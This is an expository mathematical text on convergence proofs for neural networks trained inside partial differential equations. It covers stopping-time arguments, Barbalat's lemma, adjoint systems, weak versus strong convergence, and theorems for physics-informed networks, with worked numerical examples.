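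For networks of finite width, Riedl and colleagues also require the integral of α^(4/3) to be finite. The rate 1/(1 + s) satisfies this, but (1 + s)^(−0.7) does not, although it meets the other conditions. They use the extra condition only to prove that the finite-width training equations have a solution for all training times. They also make further smoothness assumptions on the coefficients and the starting function to guarantee that solutions exist, but any other conditions that guarantee this could replace those assumptions.

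## How do stopping times and a second adjoint rule out endless oscillation?

The convergence proof for the neural PDE needs the dissipation Q = (û, Tû) to go to zero. The bound on total dissipation does not guarantee this, because it still allows late spikes. Suppose Q, as a function of effective time τ, has a triangular spike of height 1 and width 2^(−k) centred at each whole number k = 1, 2, 3, … and is zero elsewhere. The total area under its graph is ½, but Q does not go to zero because it reaches 1 at every k.

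A gradient flow can behave almost like this. Let a single parameter θ start at 0 and move at speed v(τ), which is 1/(1 + τ) plus the spikes. Since v is always positive and its integral is infinite, θ passes every positive value exactly once. We can therefore choose a loss J whose slope at each point is −v at the time θ reaches that point. Then θ follows the gradient flow of J, and the loss falls by ∫ v² dτ ≈ 1.7 in total. If the loss starts at 2, it stays positive, but the size of its gradient exceeds 1 at every spike.

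Q can also rise in less contrived examples. When the flow for ½(ab − 1)² starts at (1, −0.99), Q falls from about 7.8 to 0.02 as the path passes the saddle. It then rises to 0.30 before going to zero.

The artificial spikes get steeper, with spike k climbing from 0 to 1 at a slope of 2^(k+1). If Q could change by at most L per unit of effective time, each spike that rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 would have an area of at least 1/L, so a finite total area would allow only finitely many spikes.

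### The cycle of stopping times

Riedl and colleagues prove that such a constant L exists for the neural PDE:

|Q(τ₂) − Q(τ₁)| ≤ L · |τ₂ − τ₁| for all τ₁ and τ₂.

For a fixed level ε > 0, the proof combines this regularity bound with a sequence of stopping times that divides training into excursions and the periods between them.

- Excursion k starts at aₖ, the first time after the end of the previous excursion at which Q is at least ε.
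- It ends at bₖ, when Q leaves the range between half and twice its starting value Q(aₖ), or when effective time ε/(2L) has passed since aₖ, whichever comes first.

If Q is still at or above ε when an excursion ends, the next one starts immediately. The proof then has four steps.

1. Every excursion lasts for the full effective time ε/(2L). During this time Q changes by at most ε/2, which is at most half of Q(aₖ), so Q cannot leave the range early.
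2. Every excursion lowers the loss by at least ε²/(4L), because Q stays at or above ε/2 for effective time ε/(2L).
3. Between excursions the loss cannot rise, because Q is never negative.
4. The loss starts at J(0) and never falls below zero, so there are at most 4L · J(0)/ε² excursions.

After the last excursion, Q stays below ε forever. This holds for every ε > 0, so Q goes to zero. The argument relies on infinite effective time, because a finite effective time could run out during an excursion, and Q could then stay above ε/2 for the rest of training.

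For example, let L = 1, J(0) = 1 and ε = 0.1. Each excursion lasts 0.05 units of effective time and lowers the loss by at least 0.0025, so there are at most 400 excursions. For ε = 0.01, the limit is 40,000. The estimate is slightly loose, because Q starts at ε or above and falls to ε/2 only at the end of the excursion. Accounting for this raises the minimum loss reduction to 3ε²/(8L) and lowers the limit for ε = 0.1 to 266.

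The proof limits the number of excursions but not their timing. The last one could start after ten units of effective time or after ten million, so the argument gives no rate of convergence. With the learning rate 1/(1 + s), later excursions also take longer in training time. One that starts at training time s = 10,000 and lasts 0.05 units of effective time takes about 513 units of training time.

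### The regularity bound in finite dimensions

With finitely many parameters, Q is |∇J|², and the bound follows from two assumptions. The gradient's length is at most C, and the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with some constant Λ, which means that

|∇J(θ) − ∇J(θ′)| ≤ Λ · |θ − θ′|.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters at effective times τ₁ < τ₂. Riedl and colleagues give the following calculation:

|Q(τ₂) − Q(τ₁)| ≤ 2C · |∇J(θ₂) − ∇J(θ₁)| ≤ 2CΛ · |θ₂ − θ₁| ≤ 2C²Λ · (τ₂ − τ₁).

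The first step factors a difference of two squares. The last step uses the parameters' speed, |∇J|, which is at most C. The regularity bound therefore holds with L = 2C²Λ, so the gradient goes to zero by the cycle argument.

The bound C need not be assumed separately if the loss is non-negative and the Lipschitz condition holds everywhere. A single gradient step of size 1/Λ would then lower the loss by at least |∇J|²/(2Λ). Since the loss cannot fall below zero, |∇J|² is at most 2ΛJ, and therefore at most 2ΛJ(0).

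The gradient of the artificial loss with endless spikes has no Lipschitz constant Λ, because it changes by about 1 over shorter and shorter distances. The gradient of ½(ab − 1)² has none on the whole plane either, because the second derivatives of this loss grow with a and b. But it has one on every bounded region, which is enough when the path stays bounded.

Differentiating Q shows when it can rise. With H for the Hessian of the loss,

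dQ/dτ = −2 ∇J · H∇J.

Q therefore rises only while the loss curves downwards in the direction of the gradient. If the loss is convex, Q never rises, so its integral up to time τ is at least τQ(τ). This gives Q(τ) ≤ J(0)/τ without stopping times. The same reasoning applies to the neural PDE if q is linear, because the loss is then convex in the source g. The cycle argument deals with the non-convexity that a nonlinear q introduces.

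### The second-level adjoint system

For the neural PDE, the dissipation depends on the source through a chain of equations. The source g determines the solution u, u determines the adjoint û, and û determines Q = (û, Tû). Riedl and colleagues find the rate of change of Q by applying the adjoint method again, this time to Q instead of the loss. This requires two further linear equations, one for each differential equation in the chain:

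∂ŵ/∂t + Aŵ − q′(u)ŵ = 2Tû, with ŵ = 0 at t = 0,

−∂v̂/∂t + A*v̂ − q′(u)v̂ = ŵ + q″(u)ûŵ, with v̂ = 0 at t = t₁.

Both solutions are zero on the boundary of the region. The first equation runs forwards in physical time because it belongs to the adjoint equation, which runs backwards. The second belongs to the original equation and runs backwards.

To see how they give dQ/dτ, let y = du/dτ and z = dû/dτ be the rates at which training changes the solution and the adjoint. Differentiating the equations for u and û gives

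∂y/∂t + Ay − q′(u)y = dg/dτ = −Tû,

−∂z/∂t + A*z − q′(u)z = y + q″(u)ûy.

Since T is symmetric and fixed, dQ/dτ = 2(Tû, z). The rest is substitution and integration by parts:

1. Replace 2Tû by the left-hand side of the equation for ŵ and move the derivatives onto z. The equation for z turns the result into (ŵ, y + q″(u)ûy).
2. Rewrite this as (ŵ + q″(u)ûŵ, y).
3. Replace the first factor by the left-hand side of the equation for v̂ and move the derivatives onto y. The equation for y turns the result into (v̂, dg/dτ).

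The boundary terms vanish because in each integration one function is zero at the start and the other at the end. The result is

dQ/dτ = (v̂, dg/dτ) = −(Tû, v̂).

So v̂ is the gradient of Q with respect to the source, just as û is the gradient of the loss.

The ordinary differential equation x′ = sin x + g from the previous section provides a check. With x fixed at π/2 and the target 10 below it, the adjoint was p = 10(1 − t). For simplicity, let training change the source directly by −p, so that T is the identity. Then Q = ∫ p² dt ≈ 33.3. The equations for the second-level adjoints reduce to

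ŵ′ = 20(1 − t) and −v̂′ = (10t − 9)ŵ.

The first equation gives ŵ = 20t − 10t². Solving the second equation and substituting v̂ gives dQ/dτ = −∫ pv̂ dt ≈ 56.7. The dissipation rises even though the loss falls, because the loss curves downwards along its gradient.

### Which norms the proof has to control

The formula for dQ/dτ gives the regularity bound if Tû and v̂ stay bounded in mean square, meaning that the integrals of their squares stay below a constant throughout training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

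|dQ/dτ| ≤ |Tû| · |v̂| ≤ ‖T‖ · |û| · |v̂|,

where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T can stretch a function. The table lists the bounds that the proof needs.

| Function | Source term in its equation | Norms that need a bound |
|---|---|---|
| û | u − h | mean square |
| ŵ | 2Tû | mean square and maximum |
| v̂ | ŵ + q″(u)ûŵ | mean square |

The energy estimate from the previous section bounds û in terms of the starting loss alone. The same kind of estimate works for v̂, but only if its source term is bounded in mean square. This is harder to show because the source term contains the product ûŵ.

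Two functions can each have a finite mean square while their product does not. On the interval from 0 to 1, the square of x^(−0.3) has integral 2.5. Multiplying the function by itself gives x^(−0.6), and the integral of the square of that is infinite. Mean-square bounds on û and ŵ therefore do not control ûŵ. If ŵ is bounded at every point, however, then

|q″(u)ûŵ| ≤ max|q″| · max|ŵ| · |û|.

This is also where the proof uses the assumption that q″ is bounded. If q is linear, the product disappears and a mean-square bound on ŵ is enough.

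The maximum bound is for ŵ rather than û because ŵ has a better source term. The residual u − h drives û, and training controls only its mean square. The source term of ŵ is 2Tû, and T averages û against the bounded kernel K. If V is the volume of the region in space and physical time together, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|(Tû)(t, x)| ≤ max|K| · √V · |û| at every point.

Riedl and colleagues then apply a classical theorem on linear parabolic equations, which bounds the mean p-th power of the derivatives of ŵ. If p is larger than the number of space dimensions plus one, Morrey's inequality then bounds the maximum of ŵ.

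For A = −κΔ, a simpler argument is available. Suppose the source term of ŵ is at most M in absolute value and |q′| is at most c. By the maximum principle, ŵ cannot grow faster than a function m that depends only on physical time and solves m′ = cm + M with m(0) = 0. Hence

|ŵ| ≤ M(e^(ct₁) − 1)/c.

With c = t₁ = 1, the factor multiplying M is about 1.72. None of these constants depends on training time or on the size of the source g, so the regularity bound holds with the same L throughout training.

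### A shorter formula

The equations for y and ŵ differ only in their source terms, which are −Tû for y and 2Tû for ŵ. Riedl and colleagues point out this similarity when they prove that y is bounded. Since solutions are unique, ŵ = −2y, and the equations for z and v̂ then give v̂ = −2z. Along the gradient flow, the second-level adjoints are therefore −2 times the rates at which u and û change.

This leads to a formula that needs neither of them. Replace Tû in dQ/dτ = 2(Tû, z) by the left-hand side of the equation for y, with its sign reversed, and integrate by parts once:

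dQ/dτ = −2 ∫∫ (1 + q″(u)û) y² dx dt.

The integral is the second derivative of the loss in the direction in which training moves the source. The 1 in the bracket always lowers Q, and only the term with q″ can raise it. A maximum bound on y controls this term, because

∫∫ |û| y² dx dt ≤ (max|y|)² · √V · |û|.

Suppose A = −κΔ, J(0) = ½, and t₁, V and the bounds on K, q′ and q″ are all 1. The energy estimate then gives |û| ≤ 4.48, and the maximum principle gives |y| ≤ 7.70 at every point. This makes L roughly 650, so at most 130,000 excursions can start at or above ε = 0.1. Like the bound on the adjoint, L grows exponentially with the length of physical time.

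### Barbalat's lemma

In effective time, the cycle argument is a proof of Barbalat's lemma, a standard tool in control theory that Riedl and colleagues do not cite. The lemma concerns uniformly continuous functions. For such a function f and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that f changes by at most ε/2 over every interval of length δ, wherever the interval lies. In the form relevant here, the lemma states:

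If f is non-negative and uniformly continuous on [0, ∞) and has a finite integral, then f(τ) goes to zero as τ goes to infinity.

To prove it, suppose f does not go to zero. Then for some ε > 0 there are infinitely many times at which f is at least ε, and we can choose them at least δ apart. After each of these times, f stays at or above ε/2 for an interval of length δ, which adds at least εδ/2 to the integral. There are infinitely many such intervals, so the integral is infinite, which contradicts the assumption.

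The integral of the dissipation is at most J(0), and the regularity bound allows δ = ε/(2L). Each interval then adds ε²/(4L) to the integral, which is the amount by which each excursion lowers the loss. This proof doesn't use the range between half and twice the starting value.

We have to apply the lemma in effective time because, in training time, the function with a finite integral is αQ, which can go to zero because the learning rate α does, even if Q does not. The argument in effective time doesn't need a decreasing learning rate or a finite ∫ α² ds.

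Riedl and colleagues use the decreasing learning rate to show that late excursions last for at least (1 − ϑ) times the allowed effective time, where ϑ can be any number between 0 and 1. The factor (1 − ϑ) is unnecessary for a continuous flow, where effective time increases without jumps and an excursion that does not end early uses exactly the time allowed.

The lemma also holds if Q can fall arbitrarily fast, as long as it rises at a rate of at most L. Each rise from ε/2 to ε then takes effective time of at least ε/(2L), during which the loss falls by at least ε²/(4L). If Q never returns below ε/2, the loss keeps falling at a rate of at least ε/2, which cannot continue forever.

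### Where the stopping times come from

The technique comes from stochastic approximation, the study of iterative methods that work with noisy measurements. Riedl and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos on online adjoint methods, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *Gradient Convergence in Gradient Methods with Errors*. The older paper considers updates of the form

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + γₙ(dₙ + eₙ),

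where γₙ is the step size, dₙ a direction that lowers the loss and eₙ an error. The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum. If the gradient is Lipschitz continuous and the errors satisfy certain conditions, either the loss goes to −∞ or it converges to a finite value and the gradient goes to zero. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that Poljak and Tsypkin's 1973 analysis, under nearly the same conditions, had shown only that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero at arbitrarily late steps. Their result left room for endless spikes.

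When the errors are not random and shrink in proportion to the step size, the proof considers each period in which the length of the gradient rises from below ε/2 to above ε. The Lipschitz condition means that the step sizes during each rise add up to at least a fixed amount. Apart from vanishing corrections, the loss would fall by a fixed amount during every late rise, so it could not converge if there were infinitely many rises. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis say this part of their proof resembles earlier work by Walk.

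One application is the incremental gradient method, which updates the parameters after each training example instead of after a full pass through the data. The parameters have already moved when the method reaches the later examples, so it computes those examples' gradients at slightly different points. The resulting error is proportional to the step size.

With finite steps, the loss itself can rise. For late steps, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis obtain

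J(θₙ₊₁) ≤ J(θₙ) − β₁γₙ|∇J(θₙ)|² + β₂γₙ²,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. The last term allows increases, but they add up to a finite total because the sum of γₙ² is finite. This condition therefore matters for finite steps even without random noise.

Riedl and colleagues saw such increases when they used Adam to train networks of up to 5,000 units, first inside a linear heat equation and then inside the nonlinear Allen–Cahn equation. The loss fell over the long run but showed spikes and oscillations, more often for the nonlinear equation. They compare this to the edge of stability, where the training loss goes up and down over short periods but falls over long ones. Their theorem does not cover these spikes because it concerns gradient flow, along which the loss can never rise.

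### What noise adds to the problem

A large enough random error could push the gradient back below ε before the loss has fallen much. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow the variance of these errors to grow with the gradient, up to A(1 + |∇J|²) for some constant A. They do not assume that the gradient stays bounded, so the variance has no fixed upper limit either.

Their excursions start when |∇J| reaches a level δ. An excursion ends when |∇J| leaves the range between half and twice its starting value G, or when the accumulated step size would exceed a budget η. The range limits the noise relative to the gradient. During an excursion, |∇J| is at most 2G, and G is at least δ, so the variance of eₙ/G is at most

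A(1 + 4G²)/G² ≤ A(1/δ² + 4).

This bound is the same for all excursions, however large the gradient is when they start.

The scaled errors γₙeₙ/G then have finite total variance, because the sum of γₙ² is finite. The past determines G, so each scaled error still has mean zero given everything before it. The partial sums of these errors therefore form a martingale, which converges with probability one by the martingale convergence theorem. This means the noise that accumulates during a late excursion is small compared with G. For example, if γₙ = 1/n and each eₙ/G has variance 1, the total noise after step 10,000, divided by G, has a standard deviation of about 0.01.

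The budget η is small enough that the descent steps and the noise together can change the gradient by at most half of its starting size. If c₂(1 + |∇J|) bounds the length of dₙ and Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the budget satisfies

Λ · [ηc₂(1/δ + 2) + η] = ½.

The first term in the bracket limits the movement due to descent steps, relative to G, and the second allows for noise. A late excursion therefore uses nearly all of its budget, and the loss falls by more than the noise can offset.

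*Stochastic Gradient Descent in Continuous Time* (2016) applies the same method to a continuous flow driven by random noise. It divides the noise by the length of the gradient at the start of each excursion and uses martingale convergence to show that late excursions last long enough. The corresponding lemma of Riedl and colleagues has almost the same form, but their only randomness is in the starting weights, which stops mattering at infinite width.

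In probability theory, the past alone must also determine whether a stopping time has arrived. Otherwise, G could depend on future errors, and the scaled errors might no longer have mean zero. A deterministic flow has no such errors, so the proof can choose its times using the whole path. The proof also doesn't need to require that Q stay between half and twice its starting value, because the regularity bound already ensures this.

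## Does a vanishing adjoint mean that the loss goes to zero?

After using a stopping-time argument to show that the dissipation Q = (û, Tû) goes to zero, Riedl and colleagues prove that the adjoint û converges weakly to zero, and then that the solution u converges weakly to the data h. Weak convergence concerns only averages against fixed test functions, whereas the loss measures the size of u − h, so their theorem does not establish that the loss goes to zero.

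### From the dissipation to the solution

When Q goes to zero, each component cₖ = (û, eₖ) of the adjoint along an eigenfunction eₖ of T also goes to zero. The energy estimate keeps |û| bounded, so û converges weakly to zero.

To pass from û to u, multiply the adjoint equation by a smooth test function φ that vanishes near the edges of the region in space and physical time. Moving the derivatives onto φ gives

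(u − h, φ) = (û, ∂φ/∂t + Aφ − q′(u)φ).

The functions ∂φ/∂t and Aφ stay the same during training, so their inner products with û go to zero. But q′(u)φ changes with u, and weak convergence covers only fixed test functions. Riedl and colleagues apply weak convergence to this term too because q′(u)φ is square-integrable, but that is not quite enough. For example, the eigenfunctions eₖ converge weakly to zero, yet (eₖ, eₖ) is always 1.

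The paper's own bounds are enough to fill this gap. The energy estimate also bounds the space derivatives of û, and the adjoint equation then bounds its derivative in physical time. By the Aubin–Lions lemma, a standard compactness result, any sequence of functions with such bounds has a strongly convergent subsequence, because the bounds rule out ever finer oscillations. The only possible limit here is zero, so û converges strongly to zero. The troublesome term is at most max|q′| · |û| · |φ|, so it also goes to zero.

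This proves (u − h, φ) → 0 for smooth φ. The result extends to every square-integrable φ because smooth functions approximate φ and |u − h| never exceeds its starting value.

### What the theorem leaves unproved

The loss never rises, so it converges to some value J(∞) ≥ 0. Expanding the square gives

|u − h|² = |u|² − 2(u, h) + |h|².

Weak convergence implies that (u, h) goes to |h|², and therefore

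|u|² → |h|² + 2J(∞).

The loss goes to zero exactly when the size of u approaches the size of h. Otherwise, u keeps an extra part that oscillates more and more finely without shrinking. Riedl and colleagues neither prove that J(∞) is zero nor give an example in which it is positive.

The adjoint can vanish in such a case because solving a differential equation smooths out oscillations. Take the ordinary differential equation x′ = g on [0, 1], whose adjoint satisfies −p′ = r with p(1) = 0. If the residual is r = √2 cos(kπt), then p = −√2 sin(kπt)/(kπ). The loss is ½ for every k, but the size of the adjoint is 1/(kπ), which is about 0.003 at k = 100.

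Weak convergence guarantees that the average of u over any fixed region approaches the average of h, but it gives no such guarantee for nonlinear functions of u. For example, let q(u) = sin u, h = π/2 and u = h + √2 sin(kπx). As k grows, u converges weakly to h, but the average of q(u) is about 0.56 instead of q(h) = 1.

Short descriptions of the result tend to omit the word "weakly". Riedl's article for Oxford Mathematics describes convergence to the data and hence to a global minimiser, and a talk abstract published by the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) mentions only convergence to the data. The weak limit h has zero loss, but the loss during training could still level off above zero.

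### When the source grows without bound

The loss can stay above zero only if the size of the learned source g goes to infinity. Suppose |g| stays below some fixed number at a sequence of arbitrarily late training times. The original equation then bounds u and its derivatives at those times, and the Aubin–Lions lemma gives a subsequence along which u converges strongly. The limit of u must be h, so the loss goes to zero along the subsequence. Since the loss never rises, it also goes to zero as training time goes to infinity.

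In that case h also solves the equation, and its source is a weak limit of the sources. So if no square-integrable source produces h exactly, |g| must go to infinity, whether or not the loss goes to zero. Such data are common, because every solution starts from the given initial function and is zero on the boundary, and noisy measurements will usually violate both conditions.

A small example shows the output converging while the source diverges. Let x′ = g with x(0) = 0, and let the target be 1 at all times from 0 to 1. An exact fit would require x to jump at t = 0. For simplicity, let training change the source directly by −p, so that T is the identity. Expanding in the functions √2 sin((k − ½)πt) gives, for large effective time τ,

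J ≈ 0.20 · τ^(−1/2) and |g| ≈ 0.81 · τ^(1/4).

| Effective time | Loss | Size of the source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 8.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00020 | 26 |

The source turns into a spike at t = 0 that becomes taller and narrower as training continues.

In the neural PDE, the source can grow only slowly. Its speed is |Tû| ≤ √(‖T‖Q), and the total dissipation is at most J(0), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

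|g| ≤ √(‖T‖ · J(0) · τ).

With ‖T‖ = 1 and J(0) = ½, the source takes at least 200 units of effective time to reach size 10. Under the learning rate 1/(1 + s), 200 units correspond to a training time of about 10^87, so no experiment with this schedule would reveal the divergence.

Even when a suitable source exists, g may not converge to it when the solution converges. For example, an error of sin(kπt)/k in x goes to zero as k grows, but the corresponding error in g = x′ is π cos(kπt), which does not shrink. This matters if the aim is to identify the missing physics as well as to reproduce the data.

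### If the solution converges strongly

Riedl and colleagues also prove a theorem for a wider class of equations, in which q may also depend on the first and second space derivatives of u. They assume that solutions exist and that u and û both converge strongly as training time goes to infinity, and they show that the limit of û is then zero and the limit of u is h.

This proof needs no stopping times. If û had a nonzero limit, Q would eventually stay above a positive constant, which is impossible when the effective time is infinite. The adjoint equation then gives u = h.

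Riedl and colleagues describe this as a result about strong limit points. A limit point in the usual sense requires convergence only along some sequence of training times, but the theorem assumes that the whole path converges. For the original class of equations, one such sequence is enough. The limit is h by the weak-convergence theorem, so the loss, which never rises, must go to zero.

### The earlier theorem for linear equations

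The 2021 paper *PDE-constrained Models with Neural Network Terms* treats equations Au = g without physical time, where A is a self-adjoint elliptic operator whose eigenvalues all exceed some positive number. Its main loss compares only finitely many averages of the solution and the data:

J = ½ Σ (u − h, mₗ)², with l running from 1 to L.

Because the functions mₗ are fixed, weak convergence is enough to bring this loss to zero. The paper proves that the loss goes to zero at infinite width, and that for every ε > 0 there are a training time and a width beyond which the expected loss of a finite network stays below ε. But a loss of zero means only that L numbers match, so u can still differ from h in any way that leaves those numbers unchanged.

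For the full loss ½|u − h|², the paper proves a weaker kind of convergence at infinite width:

(1/s) ∫₀ˢ (u − h, φ)² ds′ → 0

for test functions φ that vanish on the boundary and for which Aφ is square-integrable. This follows from the bound on total dissipation, which limits the integral of cₖ² over all effective time to J(0)/λₖ. The paper instead states a bound that decays exponentially as training continues. That cannot be right, because the integral never decreases, but a finite bound is all the proof needs.

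The time average of a quantity can go to zero even if the quantity does not. Riedl and colleagues illustrate this with a function that has a bump of height 1 and width 2 around each of the times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. There are nine bumps before time 1,000, so the average up to then is below 0.02, but the function keeps returning to 1. Their regularity bound on Q rules out this behaviour.

For linear equations, however, the full loss goes to zero at infinite width even without that bound. The operator B in the residual equation dr/dτ = −BTB*r stays fixed during training, so the eigenfunction argument for regression applies and shows that r converges strongly to zero. Riedl and colleagues' advance is mainly in the nonlinear case, where B changes.

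The 2021 experiments used plain gradient descent, as in the theorem. In one space dimension, with ten averages against cosine functions, the final loss was 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for 5 hidden units, 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 50 and 3.9 × 10⁻¹³ for 500. In two dimensions, with 100 averages, the final loss fell from 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ for 5 units to 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 5,000. The cosines do not vanish on the boundary, although the theorem requires this of the functions mₗ.

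### Experiments with the heat and Allen–Cahn equations

The heat and Allen–Cahn experiments of Riedl and colleagues use the full loss. Both equations are solved on a 0.5 by 1 rectangle over one unit of physical time. The task was to recover the source from the solution alone. The data came from a known polynomial source, so an exact fit was possible in principle, and the experiments did not test data that no source can produce.

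They trained tanh networks of twelve widths between 1 and 5,000 units, with β = 2/3 and five random starts per width. The error fell quickly at first for both equations. It then levelled off at a higher value in narrow networks, but was still falling in wide ones after 60,000 epochs. The comparison across widths uses each run's lowest error so far, which cannot rise.

One would expect this pattern from the theory, but Riedl and colleagues did not train by gradient flow. They used Adam and clipped unusually large gradients. Adam rescales each gradient, so its first step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. They set the initial rate to 0.01 · N^(1/3) for N units, so it rises from 0.01 for one unit to about 0.17 for 5,000. In the infinite-width theorem, by contrast, each weight moves less as the network gets wider. The experiments therefore do not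 show whether the kernel stays nearly constant at these widths.

The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed to the plateaus. Riedl and colleagues cut the rate by 5% whenever the error had stopped improving for about 100 epochs, and they shortened this waiting period as training went on. If the error never improves again, all later learning rates add up to at most about 2,000 times the current one, so effective time is finite and training can stop short of the lowest error the network could reach.

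The equations also fall outside the theorem, which requires a smooth boundary, because the rectangle has corners. The cubic term in the Allen–Cahn test (u³ − u here, not the usual u − u³) also violates the bounds on q′ and q″, but this may be harmless. If the solutions stay within a fixed range during training, changing q outside that range would satisfy the bounds without affecting the run.

Finally, a computer solves these equations on a grid with finitely many points, where weak and strong convergence are the same. Oscillations finer than the grid cannot appear, so we cannot conclude from a falling error in these runs whether J(∞) is zero for the exact equation.

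## How is convergence proved when a network solves a nonlinear equation directly?

In physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) and the deep Galerkin method, the network f is itself the candidate solution of a known equation, so no separate solver is needed, as it is for a neural PDE. For a class of nonlinear equations, Sirignano and colleagues prove that at infinite width the loss goes to zero and the network converges strongly to the solution, which is more than the neural PDE theorem establishes.

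### Training a network to satisfy an equation

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced PINNs and tested them on Burgers' equation,

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²,

a simplified model of fluid flow whose solution develops a steep front. Their loss was the mean squared residual at 10,000 points inside the region, plus the mean squared error at 100 points where the initial and boundary conditions fix the solution. A network with 3,021 parameters reached a relative error of 0.067% after about a minute of training. Other runs went worse, and more points did not always help. With the same network and the same number of known values, 2,000 interior points gave an error of 6.6% and 4,000 gave 27%. Raissi and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem guarantees a global minimum.

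In *DGM*, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2017) present the deep Galerkin method, which draws new random points at every training step instead of using a grid. A grid with ten points along each axis has 10^d points in d dimensions, which is too many when d is large. Their largest test was a 200-dimensional problem of the kind used to price options on many stocks. They also warned that training might reach only a local minimum.

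The 2026 theorem concerns an idealised version of both methods. The loss averages the squared residual over the whole region, so there is no sampling noise and no gaps between training points. As in the earlier theorem for linear equations, a fixed factor χ makes the network vanish on the boundary, so the loss needs no boundary term.

### The equations in the theorem

The equations have the form

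Lu + q(u, ∇u) = g inside a bounded region, with u = 0 on its boundary.

L is a linear elliptic operator, such as −Δ, and g is a known bounded function. The known function q may depend nonlinearly on the solution and its first derivatives. Such equations are semilinear, meaning the highest derivatives enter linearly. The theorem requires q and its first two derivatives to be bounded.

A driven pendulum gives a simple example:

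−u″ − k sin u = g for 0 < x < π, with u(0) = u(π) = 0.

Here x is physical time, u is the pendulum's angle and g describes the driving torque. The pendulum has to hang straight down at the start and at the end.

In this section, |v| stands for the root mean square of v over the region, (v, w) for the mean of the product vw, and the learning rate is 1. The residual is r = Lf + q(f, ∇f) − g and the loss is J = ½|r|². If f changes by a small multiple εh of some function h, the residual changes by about εDh, where

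Dh = Lh + q_u h + q_p · ∇h.

Here q_u and q_p are the derivatives of q with respect to u and ∇u, evaluated at the current f. D is the linearised operator, which for the pendulum is Dh = −h″ − k cos(f) h.

Infinite width doesn't make this loss convex. For the pendulum, the loss's second derivative in the direction h is |Dh|² + k(r, sin(f) h²). With k = ½, g = 10 sin x, f = (π/2) sin x and h = sin x, the two terms are about 0.40 and −1.83, so the loss curves downwards in that direction.

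### A kernel that depends on the current solution

Let θ = (c, w, b) be the starting weights of a hidden unit, and let ψ_θ(x) be the gradient of χ(x) c σ(w·x + b) with respect to them. At infinite width, training follows

df/ds = −E[ψ_θ · ξ_θ], where ξ_θ = (Dψ_θ, r),

and the expectation is over the random starting weights. Applying D gives the equation for the residual, whose kernel is E[Dψ_θ(x) · Dψ_θ(y)].

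In *Global Convergence of Deep Galerkin and PINNs Methods*, the equation is linear, so this kernel stays fixed. For a nonlinear equation, the kernel changes during training because D depends on f. In the pendulum equation, for example, the term −k cos(f) h equals −kh at the start of training, but it becomes 0 wherever the angle reaches π/2 and kh wherever it reaches π. The eigenfunction proof therefore does not apply, and some eigenvalues may be zero without a further assumption.

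Zhao and Luo (2025), in *Convergence Guarantees for Gradient-Based Training of Neural PDE Solvers*, measured how the kernel matrix changed during training for Burgers' equation. They trained only the output weights of a network with 1,000 units, so f was linear in its trainable weights and the kernel matrix for the boundary points could not change. The matrix for 100 interior points moved far from its starting value within a few steps, which only the nonlinear term u ∂u/∂x can explain.

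Widening the network does not remove the effect. *The Challenges of the Nonlinear Regime for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Bonfanti, Bruno and Cipriani, 2024) proves that, under the scaling N^(−1/2), the kernel is random at the start even at infinite width, because it depends on the network's random starting output. It also proves that the kernel must change during training if training finds the solution. Under the scaling N^(−β) that Sirignano and colleagues use, the starting output vanishes and the kernel has a definite starting value, but the kernel still changes as f grows.

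### Bounds that hold throughout training

Differentiating the loss gives

dJ/ds = −Q, with Q = E|ξ_θ|² ≥ 0.

The loss never rises, so |r| never exceeds its starting value. This alone doesn't bound f, but the differential equation does. Rearranging the definition of the residual gives

Lf = g + r − q(f, ∇f),

and all three terms on the right are bounded for all training times, the last one because q is a bounded function. Elliptic regularity then bounds f and its first and second derivatives in mean square.

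The constants can be computed explicitly for the pendulum with k = ½ and |g| = 1. The network starts at f = 0, so the residual starts at −g and |r| ≤ 1. Therefore |f″| ≤ 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. Functions on this interval that vanish at both ends satisfy |f| ≤ |f′| ≤ |f″|, so 2.5 also bounds the angle and its speed. In the neural PDE, by contrast, the learned source can grow without limit.

The next step is to show that Q goes to zero. The right-hand side of the equation for df/ds averages r against smooth functions. Taking its space derivatives means differentiating ψ_θ, not r, so df/ds and its first two space derivatives are bounded at every point, uniformly in training time. Therefore r changes at a bounded rate, and because q has bounded second derivatives, so do D and Q. Since the integral of Q is at most J(0), Barbalat's lemma shows that Q goes to zero. The proof needs no second-level adjoint,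 because f is the solution candidate itself and its rate of change is an explicit integral.

### Why every limit point solves the equation

Any sequence of training times that goes to infinity has a subsequence along which f and ∇f converge strongly to f_∞ and ∇f_∞. This follows from the Rellich–Kondrachov theorem, because the second derivatives of f are bounded in mean square. The residual is only bounded, so it converges weakly to some r_∞ along a further subsequence.

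The operator D contains f and ∇f but no second derivatives of f, so the kernel converges strongly to the kernel at f_∞. Weak convergence of r is then enough to pass to the limit in Q, because the kernel averages out fine oscillations. If D_∞ denotes the linearised operator at f_∞, the result is

E|(D_∞ψ_θ, r_∞)|² = 0.

As in the linear theorem, it follows that r_∞ is orthogonal to D_∞(χσ) for every possible hidden unit σ.

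Both proofs then use sums of the functions χσ to approximate any function h that vanishes on the boundary and has two square-integrable derivatives. In *Neural Q-learning for solving PDEs*, Cohen, Jiang and Sirignano (2022) prove this is possible by approximating h by a smoother function v that also vanishes on the boundary, then approximating v/χ by an ordinary network and multiplying by χ. This works only if χ has nonzero slope at the boundary. On the interval from 0 to 1, x(1 − x) is suitable, but x²(1 − x)² is not, because every product χσ would have zero slope at the ends and sums of these products could not approximate sin(πx) together with its derivatives.

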